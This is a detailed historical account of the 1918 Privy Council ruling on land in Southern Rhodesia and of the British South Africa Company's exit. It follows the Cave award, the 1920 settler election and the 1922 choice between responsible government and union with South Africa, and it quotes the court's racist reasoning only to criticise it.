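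The lack of a proclamation of annexation did not matter either. Sumner accepted that a proclamation might carry special weight between states, but this dispute was between the Crown and one of its subjects. A proclamation only announced a decision, and the Crown could show the same decision by its actions. It had done so in the Orders in Council of 1894 and 1898, when it appointed the Company to govern, provided for reserves and approved a system of white settlement. The Crown had made itself the owner of all the land not then in private ownership by taking control of it.

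The settlers' title deeds, which all the parties accepted as valid, supported this conclusion. The Company did not own the land, so it must have been granting it on behalf of an owner, and the Crown had authorised the system. If the judges had found that nobody owned the land, every white farmer's title would have had no legal basis. Sumner admitted that this answer was possible in theory but called it "unreal".

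The argument's main weakness is the intention it attributes to the Crown. Officials had written in 1914 that there had been no conquest for the Crown and that ministers had never claimed the land. Earlier Colonial Secretaries had also treated formal annexation as important for land rights, although Sumner treated their statements as a different case because they concerned Bechuanaland, where the chiefs still ruled. Sumner was inferring a decision that no one seems to have recorded in 1894. He regretted that the matter had not been settled that year by a single sentence in an Order or agreement, before anyone knew what the land was worth.

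### What the settlers won and lost

The elected members agreed with the Crown that the Company had never owned the land privately. They could also cite the Company's own accounts. In 1896 Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, told the Company to enter all its receipts as public revenue, and it eventually did. After settlers began to dispute its ownership in 1902, it removed land sales from the public accounts. Sumner thought the parties had given this too much weight, since a bookkeeping mistake could not create or destroy a title.

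Sumner accepted the settlers' first contention but rejected their third, that the unalienated land was an endowment for the country's future and must pass to the next government. He replied that when an administrator gives up office, the property he administered returns to the Crown that appointed him. Nothing had bound the Crown in advance, so it could dispose of the land as it wished. Subject to any sum owed to the Company, the settlers would have to obtain the land from Britain.

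### How the judges dismissed African ownership

Scott, for the Africans, argued that they had owned the land since long before the Company or the Crown arrived. He said that only legislation or their own consent could end that ownership, and that Parliament and the Crown had passed no such law and the Africans had never agreed to give up the land. If the Company had any title, he argued, it was as a trustee, and the land would return to the Africans when the Company ceased to govern. Scott could rely on the established presumption that a conqueror respects private property unless he expressly takes it away.

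The Privy Council first questioned who the claimants were. Many Africans had moved since 1893, and the judges doubted that, for the purpose of inheriting property, the Ndebele and Shona of 1918 were the same communities Lobengula had ruled. Counsel described the ownership as tribal or communal, but Sumner said no one had explained exactly what this meant. The rights could survive the conquest only if they were of the same kind as private property.

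To decide whether Africans' customary claims to land were property rights, Sumner ranked societies. Some peoples, he said, were "so low in the scale of social organization" that courts could not treat their customs as property rights. Others had legal ideas as precise as England's, which a court could enforce once it had studied them. He placed the Africans of Southern Rhodesia between the two but closer to the bottom. He relied largely on a description of Lobengula as an unaccountable tyrant who allotted garden plots to his subjects. He also quoted a South African judge's remark that separate ownership of land was foreign to African ideas.

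Sumner also argued that if Africans had owned the whole country before 1893, no settler or even traveller could have entered without their permission. That would have been incompatible with white settlement, which both the Company and the Crown had set out to achieve. But the Africans' claim could be true even if it made the settlement unlawful. Sumner was using the success of the occupation as evidence against the rights of the people whose land the settlers occupied.

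He then reached a conclusion that did not depend on the ranking. If African rights were not private property, the Crown acquired the power to dispose of them by conquest. If they were, the Orders of 1894 and 1898 had extinguished them by confining protected tribal life to reserves and opening the rest of the country to white people without African consent. He therefore considered further inquiry unnecessary and concluded, "Whoever now owns the unalienated lands, the natives do not."

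The judges applied different standards to the Company and to Africans. When the Company claimed that the Crown had silently given it the land, Sumner found it impossible that so large a grant could have taken place "without a word said or a paper signed". Yet he inferred that the Crown had taken the same land from Africans through Orders that never expressly abolished their ownership. The 1898 Order even confirmed that Africans could buy and sell land on the same conditions as anyone else. The distinction can be defended, because the Orders set up a land system that overrode African occupation, whereas no comparable act transferred the land to the Company. But that defence concerns what the Crown did after the conquest and does not support the ranking of societies.

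### The ruling in later courts

The Privy Council took a very different approach three years later in *Amodu Tijani v The Secretary, Southern Provinces* (1921). The colonial government of Southern Nigeria had taken land at Apapa, near Lagos, for public purposes. Amodu Tijani, head of the Oluwa family, claimed compensation for the land's full value on behalf of his community. The local court had allowed him only the value of a chief's right to control the land and collect a small tribute.

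Lord Haldane, who delivered the judgment, warned against forcing African land rights into English legal categories. He quoted a former chief justice of Lagos who had found individual ownership "quite foreign to native ideas", almost the same observation Sumner used. But Haldane drew the opposite conclusion, that land belonged to the community and its members' right to use and enjoy it was a real title. The government had to pay for that title as it would for full ownership, except where the land was unoccupied.

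A lawyer could reconcile the two decisions by pointing to differences between the cases. The king of Lagos had ceded his territory by treaty in 1861, and Britain had recognised existing rights there. A colonial law of 1903 also assumed that communities could own land and provided for compensation. Haldane did not overrule or even mention the Rhodesian case, but his method was hard to reconcile with Sumner's. He held that courts should not presume that a change of sovereign disturbed private rights, and that they had to study the history and customs of the particular community. He found no evidence that even an earlier African conquest of Lagos had disturbed the communal title. Sumner, by contrast, had decided against the Africans of Southern Rhodesia while admitting that he did not know exactly what their rights had been.

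In 1992 the High Court of Australia considered the ranking in Mabo v Queensland (No 2), a claim by the Meriam people of the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait. Justice Gerard Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, quoted Sumner's passage and refused to let Australian law keep denying land rights on the basis of such a scale, an approach he called unjust and discriminatory. He relied on *Amodu Tijani* for the principle that native title could survive a change of sovereign. The court recognised the Meriam people's title, but it also accepted a stricter version of Sumner's alternative ground, that a government could extinguish native title if its intention was clear and plain.

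Critical Legal Thinking describes the 1918 decision as the empire's "most expressly and egregiously racist justification" for dispossession, and Sumner's language supports that description. The alternative ground still matters because the Africans of Southern Rhodesia would have lost in 1918 even without the ranking. To win, they needed a court that would require the Crown to state plainly that it was taking their property.

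### What the Company could still recover

The judges gave the Company a right to repayment in place of the land. Sumner compared it to an agent employed by a landowner to develop an estate. If the agent has to spend his own money on the work, the law presumes that the landowner will repay him unless they have agreed otherwise. The Company had to spend its own money because the new country needed roads, bridges, telegraphs and railways long before land sales could pay for them. Its 1894 agreement with the Crown did not say who would bear the loss, so the presumption applied.

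The Crown could have objected that the Company had accepted this risk with its charter. In 1898 the Company asked for its deficits to become a public debt, and the Colonial Office refused. Sumner read that refusal narrowly, as a decision not to burden a small colony with debt before it could govern itself. He accepted that the Company had worked without a fee in the hope that good government would make its minerals valuable, but he found no evidence that its shareholders had also agreed to give away their capital. The Attorney-General helped the Company by conceding that legitimate deficits would have to become a public debt "when the time comes".

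The Company had a right to be reimbursed for proper administrative spending, including deficits from earlier years. While it governed, it could reimburse itself by selling unalienated land. If the Crown ended Company rule, it had to make sure the Company recovered whatever remained unpaid, either from further land sales or, if the Crown gave the land away, from public funds. The judges left others to decide which expenses were proper and how much the Company was owed.

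After the judgment, the Company could recover from land sales what it had spent on government, but any further gain from the unsold land belonged to the Crown. The directors had kept governing at a loss partly because they expected shareholders to receive that gain. Further years in office could still bring in more settlers and raise land prices, but the shareholders would no longer profit from the increase.

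MacKenzie, in *Chartered Africans, colonial office, settlers and BSA Co. Rhodesia, 1890 1923*, concludes that the decision "virtually destroys the Company's position" and unintentionally gave the settlers more freedom to pursue their own aims. That is persuasive for the Company as a government, but its business was in a better position than this conclusion suggests. Sumner treated the Company's mineral rights under the Rudd concession as private property that the Crown had always recognised. The Company also now had a legal claim for its past losses, which it could enforce in full only by giving up the administration.

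Africans gained neither land nor compensation. According to the Lords debate in Hansard, those living on unalienated land had been paying the Company £1 a head in annual rent, on top of the hut tax, because it claimed to be their landlord. The judgment ended that claim, but Africans still had to pay rent. In July 1923 a minister told the Commons that they could live on unalienated land if they paid "a small rent", and that the court had settled the question of ownership (Hansard, 1923).

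The Spectator (1918) praised the judgment as "a model of good law and good sense". The Crown formally approved it on 2 August, but Walter Long told the Commons in October that he saw no need for immediate action, according to Hansard (1918). On 21 November 1918 the Company submitted a provisional statement of what it had spent in Southern Rhodesia on the Crown's behalf, according to Hansard (1919). Lord Cave's commission later put the sum due at £4,435,225.

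## The Company prepares to leave and the settlers win a vote, 1917–1922

In 1917, before the judges heard the land case, the Company publicly sought to merge Southern Rhodesia with Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia), which it also governed. Meanwhile, one of its directors was secretly finding out whether the Union of South Africa would buy the Company out.

The Legislative Council voted for the merger that spring, according to *Europe and Africa*. Northern Rhodesia was almost twice the size of Southern Rhodesia but had only about 2,100 white residents, according to *Future of Rhodesia* (1921), a New Zealand Herald report. A merger would have nearly tripled the area a settler government had to run while adding very few voters. This would probably have made Britain even less willing to hand over power. Opponents could not vote out the members who had approved the merger, because there would be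 no election until six months after the war.

Leading members of the Rhodesia Agricultural Union responded by founding the Responsible Government Association immediately after the Union's annual congress. A meeting in Bulawayo in September 1917 launched the campaign. Charles Coghlan did not become the Association's president until 1919, although *Europe and Africa* describes him as leading the movement from the beginning. The most active figure in its first two years was Ethel Tawse Jollie, a writer and former magazine editor from Britain whose first husband had been the Company's first Administrator of Mashonaland.

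In *The Life and Times of Ethel Tawse Jollie*, Lowry (1989) calls Tawse Jollie the Association's real founder. He has good evidence that she built the organisation, but farm leaders had been demanding self-government since 1912 and had already fought one election over it. Lee points out that most of the Association's early leaders were farmers and that much of its early support was rural.

### The campaign of 1918

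Tawse Jollie toured the country between June and August 1918. By the time she reached Bulawayo in July, she had set up five branches, and she planned three more on the way back to Mashonaland. Each branch would send delegates to a central council in proportion to its membership. New members signed a pledge to seek responsible government at the "earliest moment after the war". They could disagree about everything else, including whether the colony should eventually join South Africa. She thought that it would, but wanted Rhodesians to have their own government first so that they could negotiate the terms.

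She offered something to most groups of white voters. Railway workers would get new lines to build, and returning soldiers would get land. White children, nearly a third of whom she said were illiterate, would get free and compulsory schooling. She compared the cause to President Wilson's principle of self-determination, although she claimed that right only for the white minority.

Her opponents replied that the colony could not afford to govern itself. She said the administration had run a surplus of £100,000 since the war began. The Rhodesia Herald, which supported the Company, answered that she had left out fencing loans, public works and buildings. It said that including them turned the £350,000 surplus she claimed for 1909–14 into a deficit of more than £170,000. She replied that every other country borrowed for such things instead of paying for them out of a single year's taxes.

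They disagreed more about what to count than about the figures. By either count, taxes covered the day-to-day cost of government but not new building, so a self-governing Rhodesia would need to borrow. Rhodesia had no way to borrow under the Company. According to Tawse Jollie, the Colonial Office had recently withdrawn even the administration's right to borrow from the Company.

She also warned audiences about the Company's secret negotiations and said settlers might find themselves in the Union before they could vote. There had been secret talks, and most of the Company's directors did not learn of them until January 1919.

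### The directors change their minds

Baron Emile d'Erlanger, a director, approached the South African government in 1917, apparently on behalf of the board's executive committee. Rönnbäck and Broberg found the evidence in the papers of Philip Lyttelton Gell, who became the Company's chairman that year. Some directors had considered a sale to South Africa as early as 1908, before the Union existed. The idea came back in 1917 because the directors were beginning to fear losing the land case. In July the board first admitted to shareholders that it might lose, and assured them of a "large and satisfactory settlement" if it did.

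South Africa was the only plausible buyer. It wanted the territory and could afford the railways, the public works and some of the rights the Company had acquired by concession. The directors insisted on secrecy because they did not want the public to think they had started the talks.

The executive committee's secret memorandum of April 1918 still set out the policy of governing "for as long as possible". But d'Erlanger, one of its five signatories, had already been asking about a sale, so at least some of the directors were preparing for that policy to fail.

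The judgment in July removed the main reason for the policy, because shareholders could no longer profit from the unsold land. Gell told their annual meeting on 7 August that "since the land is not yours", the capital to develop it would have to come from someone else. In October Drummond Chaplin, the Company's Administrator in Salisbury, and the director Lewis Michell both wrote that they hoped the Company could soon give up governing. At the 1919 meeting the directors said publicly that they did not want to prolong Company rule if Rhodesians were ready to govern themselves.

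The refusal to fund more deficits changed the argument in Rhodesia. Most of the elected members had won their seats in 1914 by promising to keep the Company. One advantage of Company rule was that its shareholders paid for whatever taxes did not cover. These members now said that if the country had to live on its own revenue and credit, it "might as well have the management of its own affairs". People who had supported the Company to save money could now support the Association on the same grounds.

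Coghlan, who had long opposed the farmers' parties, changed sides too and was elected president of the Association in 1919. He was the colony's best-known politician, and his presidency made the Association harder to dismiss as a farmers' pressure group. Lee doubts that the Association would have done much better than the League of 1912 without the land judgment. This seems right, because the farmers had much the same grievances in 1914, when they lost.

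The Company still had railways and mineral rights to protect in both Rhodesias, and Gell described these assets as a source of future profit. In August 1919 the Legislative Council asked Britain whether the mineral rights were valid. The British government replied that the Crown had always recognised them, but added that "interested parties" were free to challenge them. After losing the land in court, the directors had good reason to worry about a government led by the people who had questioned the Company's mineral rights.

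### How Lord Cave's commission reached its figure

The Company also hoped to be compensated for its past administrative deficits, and within two weeks of the judgment it had produced a preliminary claim of almost £8 million. Britain appointed a commission under Lord Cave, a senior judge, in July 1919. Both sides agreed that they would accept the commission's decision and that the Company would receive the money only when its rule ended.

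The commission had to decide how much of the Company's spending up to 31 March 1918 had gone on government, and how much public revenue to set against it. It heard evidence from the Company, the British government and the Legislative Council. It also looked for land that the Company had sold below market price. Selling land cheaply to a favoured mining company could help the Company's business while leaving less money in the public account, so part of the resulting deficit was a hidden subsidy. Repaying that part would have made the public pay for the Company's commercial decisions.

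In September 1919 the director Dougal Malcolm telegraphed the board that the commission's attitude was "exceedingly friendly". Investors had also been optimistic, and the shares had risen in the second half of 1918. As the newspapers reported more hostile evidence, the price stopped rising and then fell, to 13s. 3d. at the end of 1920.

The Company's final claim was for £7,866,000, or about £18 million with interest. The Spectator (1921) gives the sum before interest as £7,886,117, but *Europe and Africa* and the cable in the Dominion both give £7,866,000, so the magazine may have misprinted a digit. The Company wanted interest at 5 per cent and, according to Hansard (1920), calculated it on each year's deficit from the middle of that year. Many of the deficits dated from the 1890s, so the interest came to more than the deficits.

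Cave's commission published its decision on 20 January 1921. It refused all the interest and awarded the Company £4,435,225, which was about 56 per cent of the main account and a quarter of the total claim.

Even this figure was provisional. According to *Europe and Africa*, the commission found what "would have been due" if Company rule had ended on 31 March 1918, but it did not say who should pay. It also left some of the land to be valued later. The Company had taken some land for its own business and had granted much more to company promoters and others for something other than cash. The value of both would be deducted from the award.

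Josiah Wedgwood, the MP who had objected to the unequal funding of the land case, thought this deduction might cancel the debt. Hansard (1921) records him telling the Commons that the Company had granted more than 15,920,000 acres without a cash payment and valued alienated land at an average of 7s. 6d. an acre. At that price the land was worth nearly £6 million, so the Company would have owed money to the Crown. He wanted an independent valuation because the Company had publicly offered about £100,000, or a penny and a half an acre.

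Winston Churchill, by then Colonial Secretary, accepted the acreage but questioned the price because he did not know how it compared with the land's value when the Company granted it. Although this did not make the Company's offer any more reasonable, it was a fair objection to Wedgwood's sum, since much of the land had changed hands in the 1890s, when almost nobody was farming it.

Churchill did not expect British taxpayers to pay the award. He said there was a case that the country's assets would cover it, and the largest public asset was unalienated land. Wedgwood asked him to promise that nobody would take land from Africans and sell or mortgage it to pay the Company. Churchill said it was impossible to deal with such questions yet.

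Because the award carried no interest, the shareholders would lose money by waiting for payment. At the 5 per cent they had asked for, £4,435,225 would have earned about £222,000 a year. Payment in October 1924 would be worth about £740,000 less to them than the same sum paid in January 1921. The Company would also receive no interest on the capital it had put into public works.

The directors were angry. In a handwritten note from January 1921, someone, probably Gell, complained that neither the British government nor Coghlan's party had shown the shareholders any gratitude. He thought the board could no longer justify spending the Company's "shrinking Capital" in Rhodesia when it was certain to lose the money. Investors took the news more calmly because the share price had already fallen in anticipation of a poor result.

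### The election of April 1920

While Cave was still hearing evidence, the settlers had held their postponed election. They already knew London was reluctant to grant responsible government. In August 1919 Lord Milner, then Colonial Secretary, had written that he was unwilling to do so at present. Lord Buxton, the High Commissioner, explained the decision in a speech at Salisbury that month, as a minister later told the Commons (Hansard (1920)).

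Officials worried that the white population was too small for responsible government. Sir Henry Lambert of the Colonial Office wrote in 1919 that it was "without precedent" to let 30,000 white people rule a million black people in this way. He cited Natal, a small settler colony with a large African majority, as a warning of how difficult this could be. MacKenzie quotes his minute in *Southern Rhodesia and responsible government* (1978).

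The vote took place on 30 April 1920. About 62 per cent of the 11,098 registered voters took part, electing 13 members.

| Group | Votes | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Government Association | 3,245 | 9 |
| Joint candidates of the Association and the Labour Party | 578 | 2 |
| Independent Labour | 417 | 1 |
| Other independents, mostly in favour of keeping the Company | 1,577 | 1 |
| Unionists | 677 | 0 |
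| Labour Party alone | 271 | 0 |

Historians differ on how many seats the Association won. *Europe and Africa* gives it 11, which matches the nine it won alone plus the two it won jointly with Labour. Lee gives it 12, but she seems to have included Francis Hadfield, an Independent Labour candidate who defeated the Association's candidate in Bulawayo South. Eleven is therefore the better figure for the Association and its allies, while 12 is probably the number of members who favoured responsible government. The remaining member was Robert Fletcher, who won the Western district by two votes after a Labour candidate took 94 that might have gone to the Association.

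Tawse Jollie won the Eastern district easily and became the first woman in the colony's legislature. Raleigh Grey, the mining leader whose moderate parties had undercut earlier movements against the Company, lost his seat, as did most of the other sitting members who stood against the Association.

Farmers, Afrikaners, white workers and clerks provided most of the Association's votes. White workers had played little part in politics before the war. They distrusted the Company as a capitalist employer, and many also distrusted the Union, which they thought the Rand mine owners controlled. Their alliance with the farmers gave the Association the town seats that the League had failed to win in 1914.

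The result showed more clearly that voters rejected the Company than what they wanted in its place. The Unionists contested only a few seats, and other candidates wanted to keep the charter or have a limited form of representative government. Lee therefore warns against treating the election as a direct contest between responsible government and the Union. Even so, the Association and its joint candidates won 56 per cent of the vote, and one of its members ran unopposed.

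### Milner offers a loan and a delay

In May 1920 the new Council used the right the settlers had gained in the supplemental charter of 1915 to ask the Crown for responsible government. The request passed by 12 votes to 5, one vote more than the absolute majority it needed. The opponents argued only that the change was premature, and Milner agreed.

Milner did not reply until December. The Administrator put his answer before the Council the following month, and the Dominion printed a cable about it alongside the news of the Cave award. Milner wanted the Company to stay until after the next election, due in 1923. If the new Council still wanted responsible government, Britain would grant it no later than October 1924, when the Company's extra ten years ran out. Until then, the settlers would have gained nothing from the clause that let them ask for responsible government early.

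Milner also offered a development loan of £150,000 a year. Coghlan welcomed the money but rejected the delay. Lee argues that the offer changed the directors' minds again. They had wanted to leave because they did not want to put more capital into Rhodesia, and now Britain would provide some instead. With a few more years in office, they might persuade the voters to join the Union, which seemed likely to give the Company a better price.

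Rönnbäck and Broberg, by contrast, stress how urgently the directors wanted to leave after the Cave award. The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because the directors wanted their money soon but also cared about who would govern after them. If they left quickly under the 1920 resolution, Coghlan's party would take over, and the directors would wait years for payment while a hostile government ruled over their mines and railways. The Union could pay at once and buy the railways as well. The loan made it cheaper to wait for that sale, although the award kept losing value.

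Rönnbäck and Broberg show that by 1919 the directors had accepted that Company rule would end. The settlers no longer had to force them out, but they did have to stop them from arranging a sale to South Africa before the colony had its own government. This qualifies the claim in Lee's thesis that the settlers replaced the Company in spite of its opposition.

### Churchill and the Buxton committee

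Milner left office soon afterwards, and Churchill replaced him in February 1921. Malcolm expected Churchill to be neither hostile nor especially helpful to the Company, but was fairly sure Churchill would favour the Union. Churchill had worked on the settlement that gave the defeated Boer republics self-government in 1906 and 1907, and Malcolm thought he would see the Union as its result.

On 7 March Churchill asked a committee to advise when Southern Rhodesia should receive responsible government, and with what limits, and he chose Buxton to lead it. Buxton had recently returned from South Africa, and Lee considers him perhaps the most sympathetic to the settlers of anyone connected with the Colonial Office. His appointment made outright refusal unlikely.

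The committee finished in April, and Britain published its report in May. Buxton and his colleagues treated the 1920 election as having settled the principle. They recommended that the Colonial Office draft a constitution and put it to the voters, so that people would be judging a definite plan. If the voters accepted it, Britain would formally annex the country, a step it had never taken. Their main proposals were:

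- a single elected chamber of 26 to 30 members, because the white population was too small to need two;
- a premier and five other ministers;
- a Land Board of three to manage the unalienated land;
- continued protection of Africans by the High Commissioner, with reserves that no one could sell or give away except in special cases.

According to The Spectator (1921), the Land Board would work under the High Commissioner until the Company had received its award. The settlers would therefore have their own government before they gained the public land.

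The committee modelled the constitution on Natal's of 1893 and added reservations covering Africans and Crown land. Two years earlier, Lambert had used Natal to show why responsible government was dangerous. The committee evidently believed that British oversight would prevent the same problems, but Britain's similar powers over the Company had protected Africans only when officials chose to use them.

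MacKenzie thinks nobody has adequately explained why the Colonial Office gave way. Churchill later told Godfrey Huggins, a future prime minister of the colony, "I still don't know why I did it." Lee credits the settlers' long and noisy campaign. She adds that it might have failed a few years later, because British policy was turning against giving small settler populations control over African majorities.

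Money probably mattered as well. The Company would not pay for more deficits, and under direct rule from London the Treasury might have had to. Milner's plan already required Britain to lend £150,000 a year. If Britain did not want to govern the country itself, it needed someone willing to take over the costs, and the only candidates were the settlers and the Union.

### How the Union got onto the ballot

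Both the Company and the Unionists saw the Buxton report as a defeat. The Rhodesia Union Association warned that the colony could not bear the debts that self-government would bring. Coghlan thought it could manage an estimated £2 million. He now had the support of Sir Francis Newton, who had been the Company's treasurer and had stood against the Responsible Government Association in 1920. Newton's change of sides surprised the directors, who blamed the report. It also gave Coghlan a colleague who knew the public accounts well.

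Jan Smuts, the Union's prime minister, objected to the form of the referendum. Buxton had proposed a vote for or against responsible government early in 1922. Smuts wanted joining the Union to be an option on the ballot, and he believed Rhodesians would choose it if they had more time. This was awkward for Churchill, because the Unionists had done so badly in 1920.

The position of Rhodesians who favoured union with South Africa was improving, however. In February 1921 Smuts had won a larger majority in South Africa after merging his party with the mainly English-speaking Unionist Party. Rhodesian supporters of union said this should calm fears of Afrikaner nationalism, though sceptics noted that he had taken seats from Labour, not the Nationalists. By June the Rhodesia Union Association claimed 1,500 members.

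Coghlan tried to keep the option of joining the Union off the ballot. When Fletcher proposed in May that the settlers' delegates ask for it to be included, Coghlan rejected the motion. The elected members accepted the Buxton report in outline, and Churchill invited their delegates to London at once, as Hansard (1921) records. The Union Association then organised a petition, which 8,104 settlers signed.

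Over a thousand more people signed the petition than had voted in the 1920 election. Some of them probably preferred responsible government to joining South Africa but still wanted both choices on the ballot. Even so, the petition made it hard to argue that the 1920 election had settled the matter. When Coghlan and three other delegates arrived in London, Churchill used it to press them to include union with South Africa on the ballot, and they agreed.

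In return, Coghlan got most of what he wanted. The talks lasted until the end of 1921 and produced a draft constitution, which the Legislative Council approved in January 1922. Smuts, who did not want to be the next to lose to him, remarked that Coghlan had "played his cards well" and beaten both the British government and the Company.

The Company had been negotiating with the Colonial Office at the same time. Its directors wanted special protection for their mineral rights and railways in case Coghlan's party came to power. Officials first told them this was unjustified, but Churchill was more sympathetic when he met them in November 1921. Michell had hoped that Churchill might "serve our turn better than Milner", and the draft did give the mineral rights special protection. The Company's shares, which had fallen to 10s. in October, recovered for a time when investors learned about the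 draft.

The Union's terms took longer. A Rhodesian delegation met Smuts in 1922 and came home encouraged, but with nothing definite. The Company was still bargaining with Smuts over its own price, and Lee thinks he was also delaying deliberately, to give the Unionists time to win support. Coghlan ended the delay by introducing the referendum law before the Union had published its offer.

Churchill told the Commons in July that he had been inclined to wait longer, but that the elected members wanted the vote as soon as possible (Hansard (1922)). Wedgwood thought this unfair to the voters, who still did not know how much debt they would take on if they chose self-government.

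## The two offers put to the voters in 1922

Wedgwood's worry about debt applied only to responsible government. Nobody could tell voters what it would cost, although they could study a detailed constitution for it. The Union of South Africa offered precise sums of money, but only a minority of the seats in its parliament.

On 22 December 1921, Churchill sent the High Commissioner the draft letters patent, the Crown document that would serve as the constitution (Hansard, 1922). The Union government published its own terms in Cape Town on 31 July 1922, less than three months before the vote. New Zealand newspapers printed cabled summaries, including the Press Association's *Southern Rhodesia* and *South African Union*.

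The Crown enacted the constitution as the *Southern Rhodesia Constitution Letters Patent* (1923). The Bodleian Libraries' catalogue lists telegrams from as late as August 1923 about alterations to the draft. The enacted text is still probably a good guide to what voters saw about the assembly, the ministers and British control, but a poor guide to the financial terms, which Britain and the Company settled after the vote.

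| Subject | Responsible government | Joining the Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | An assembly of 30 elected members | 10 seats in the Union's House of Assembly, rising to 17, and a provincial council of 20 |
| Executive | Up to six ministers, including a premier | The Union cabinet, with an Administrator as its agent in Rhodesia |
| Laws affecting Africans | Made by the assembly, with a British veto over discriminatory ones | The responsibility of the Union government |
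| Taxes | The assembly's decision | Union taxes, but no change to the income-tax exemption for three years |
| Development money | Whatever the colony could raise or borrow | At least £500,000 a year for ten years |
| Debt | An estimated £2 million | None owed separately by Rhodesia to the Company |
| Railways | No immediate change of ownership | Part of the Union's state system |
| The Company's minerals | Kept by the Company, with special protection | Kept by the Company until the Union could buy them |

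### The assembly and its ministers

The Buxton committee had recommended a single elected chamber, but a Press Association cable of January 1922 reported that the draft provided for two. Both are consistent with the enacted text, which provided for an upper house but left the assembly to create it by a later law. Until then, the assembly would legislate alone. Each assembly could sit for up to five years.

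A Governor would represent the Crown and could appoint up to six ministers. After the first election, a minister had four months to win a seat or leave office. Section 37, on ministers, did not require them to command a majority. But tax and spending bills had to begin in the assembly, so a ministry that lost the assembly's support would soon run out of money.

The assembly could change most of the constitution if two-thirds of its members, or 20 of the 30, voted for the change and the Crown approved it. It could not change the amending rule itself, the list of laws that needed British approval, the sections on African administration or the Governor's salary.

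The constitution did not protect the right to vote in this way. It adopted the existing electoral laws but let the new legislature replace them, so the settlers would control the property and income tests that already kept nearly all Africans off the voters' roll.

### The reserved powers

Under section 28, the Governor had to hold back certain laws until the Crown had considered them. He could assent at once only if London had already instructed him, or if the law would not take effect without the Crown's approval. The laws he had to reserve included:

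- any law that placed "conditions, disabilities or restrictions" on Africans that did not also apply to people of European descent, except over arms, ammunition and liquor;
- any law that changed the parts of the constitution the assembly was free to amend;
- the law creating an upper house.

A reserved law lapsed unless the Governor announced the Crown's assent within a year of receiving the law. The Crown could also cancel any other law within a year of the Governor's assent.

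The Order in Council of 1898 had already contained the rule on discrimination, and The London Gazette printed almost the same words in an earlier Order that restricted the Company's power to make laws. Britain had written the rule for a company and was now applying it to a settler parliament. The Company's shareholders had little reason to care whether an African could buy a particular farm, but many of the new assembly's voters would be competing with Africans for land or depending on them for labour.

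The text also limited this power. It applied only to new laws, so existing restrictions would continue. The Governor could send the assembly a draft bill, which members had to consider but did not have to pass. A law that set the same test for everyone did not have to go to London under the discrimination rule. The assembly could, for example, raise the income a voter needed, even if the change excluded far more Africans than Europeans.

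Britain also kept some control over daily administration. A minister told the Commons in 1925 that the constitution reserved certain powers over African administration to the High Commissioner for South Africa (Hansard, 1925). How far officials used any of these powers would depend on how willing they were to quarrel with an elected government.

### Land, minerals and an unknown debt

The British negotiators protected the Company's mineral rights more clearly than any of its other property. The enacted constitution transferred the Crown's land to the new government "save and except the Company's rights to minerals therein". Farmers had started the movement for self-government because of what prospectors could do on their land, and under this constitution the Company would still own the minerals beneath it.

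The draft did not commit the colony to buying the railways. Lee notes that the Responsible Government Association could promise railway employees only that it would respect their existing rights if the colony ever bought the railways. The Company would therefore keep its railway interests, but under a government led by people who had spent years attacking the Company.

The Buxton committee had wanted a separate Land Board to manage the unalienated land until the Company received its award. The final constitution placed the land directly under the new government, but only in return for £2 million, under a 1923 settlement between Britain and the Company.

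In May 1922 Edward Wood, the junior Colonial Office minister, told the Commons that Britain would accept no financial liability under the draft except for any public works and buildings it bought from the Company (Hansard). These were worth about £830,000 in 1918, and clause 51 of the draft required any money advanced for them to be repaid within twelve months. Wood added that the government and the Company still disagreed about the administrative deficits and might go back to court. In July Churchill postponed deciding what to deduct from the Cave award until after the referendum (Hansard).

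The £2 million that Coghlan thought the colony could afford was therefore only an estimate. It was less than half of the Cave award, so he presumably assumed large deductions or payment from land sales. At 5 per cent, interest on £2 million would be £100,000 a year. The colony would also have to repay the development loan that Milner had offered, of which Britain advanced £150,000 in 1922 and another £150,000 in 1923.

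### How the Union arrived at its terms

According to the Evening Post's *Southern Rhodesia* (1922), Churchill appointed a delegation in March 1922, chaired by Sir Drummond Chaplin, to find out the Union's terms. Chaplin worked for the Company, whose directors were negotiating to sell its Rhodesian assets to the Union government. His position gave the settlers good reason to suspect that the Company had influenced the Union's offer.

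The Star (Christchurch) reported in *Rhodesia and the Union* (1922) that the Union wanted a provisional agreement with the Company before it fixed its terms for Rhodesia, and that most delegates thought the conference had not improved the prospects of union. Lee's more cheerful account of the delegates' return best fits the Unionists among them, since Jack Keller, the railway workers' union leader, came back "keenly disappointed". *Europe and Africa* dates the Union's agreement to April, but that can only have been an outline, because the detailed terms did not appear until the end of July.

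### Ten seats, rising to seventeen

Rhodesia would start with ten members in the House of Assembly and could reach 17, as many as Natal and the Orange Free State each had. It would have five senators at first, one of them nominated, and eventually ten. *If Rhodesia Had Entered the Union in 1922*, by the historian M. A. C. Davies, gives the formula from the official terms. The country would gain a seat for every 3,250 white adult men above 12,085, the number already living there. Seven more seats would therefore require 22,750 more men, for a total of 34,835.

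Davies estimates that this would have meant a white population of about 90,000. If men had remained the same proportion of the white population as in 1921, the figure would have been nearer 97,000. Either way, the white population would have had to almost triple. It was still only 82,382 in 1946, though it might have grown faster inside the Union.

The opening offer of ten seats was much more generous than the formula for later seats. It gave 12,085 men one seat for about every 1,200, while each later seat required 3,250. At the later rate, Rhodesia would have started with three or four members. According to the Auckland Star's *Rhodesia and the Union* (1922), the Federal Council of South Africa's Nationalists protested that Rhodesia's representation was out of proportion to its population, that Rhodesia would have rights the existing provinces lacked, and that the Union could not afford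 the cost.

But ten members would be a small group in a parliament that set the country's taxes and controlled its railways and African policy. In Rhodesia, a provincial council of 20 would handle local business under an Administrator acting for the Union government. The terms promised administrative decentralisation, but the council could not have the powers of a separate parliament.

Smuts told J. B. M. Hertzog, the Nationalist leader, that he did not intend to put Rhodesia's admission to South African voters in a referendum or an election. The Taranaki Daily News' *South African Union* (1922) reports that he planned to follow the Act of Union, under which both Houses of Parliament could ask the King to admit Rhodesia.

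### Money and taxes

The Union promised at least £500,000 a year for ten years for railways, public works, irrigation and land settlement. It would also add £50,000 a year to the ordinary provincial subsidy over the same period. Together these came to at least £5.5 million. Milner had offered only a loan, worth less than a third as much each year.

Rhodesians would pay Union taxes, but their existing income-tax exemption would continue for three years. Lee says that Rhodesia exempted salaries below £1,000 a year, a high limit at the time. Many settlers who paid no income tax would therefore have to start paying it after the three years. The development grant would last more than three times as long as the exemption.

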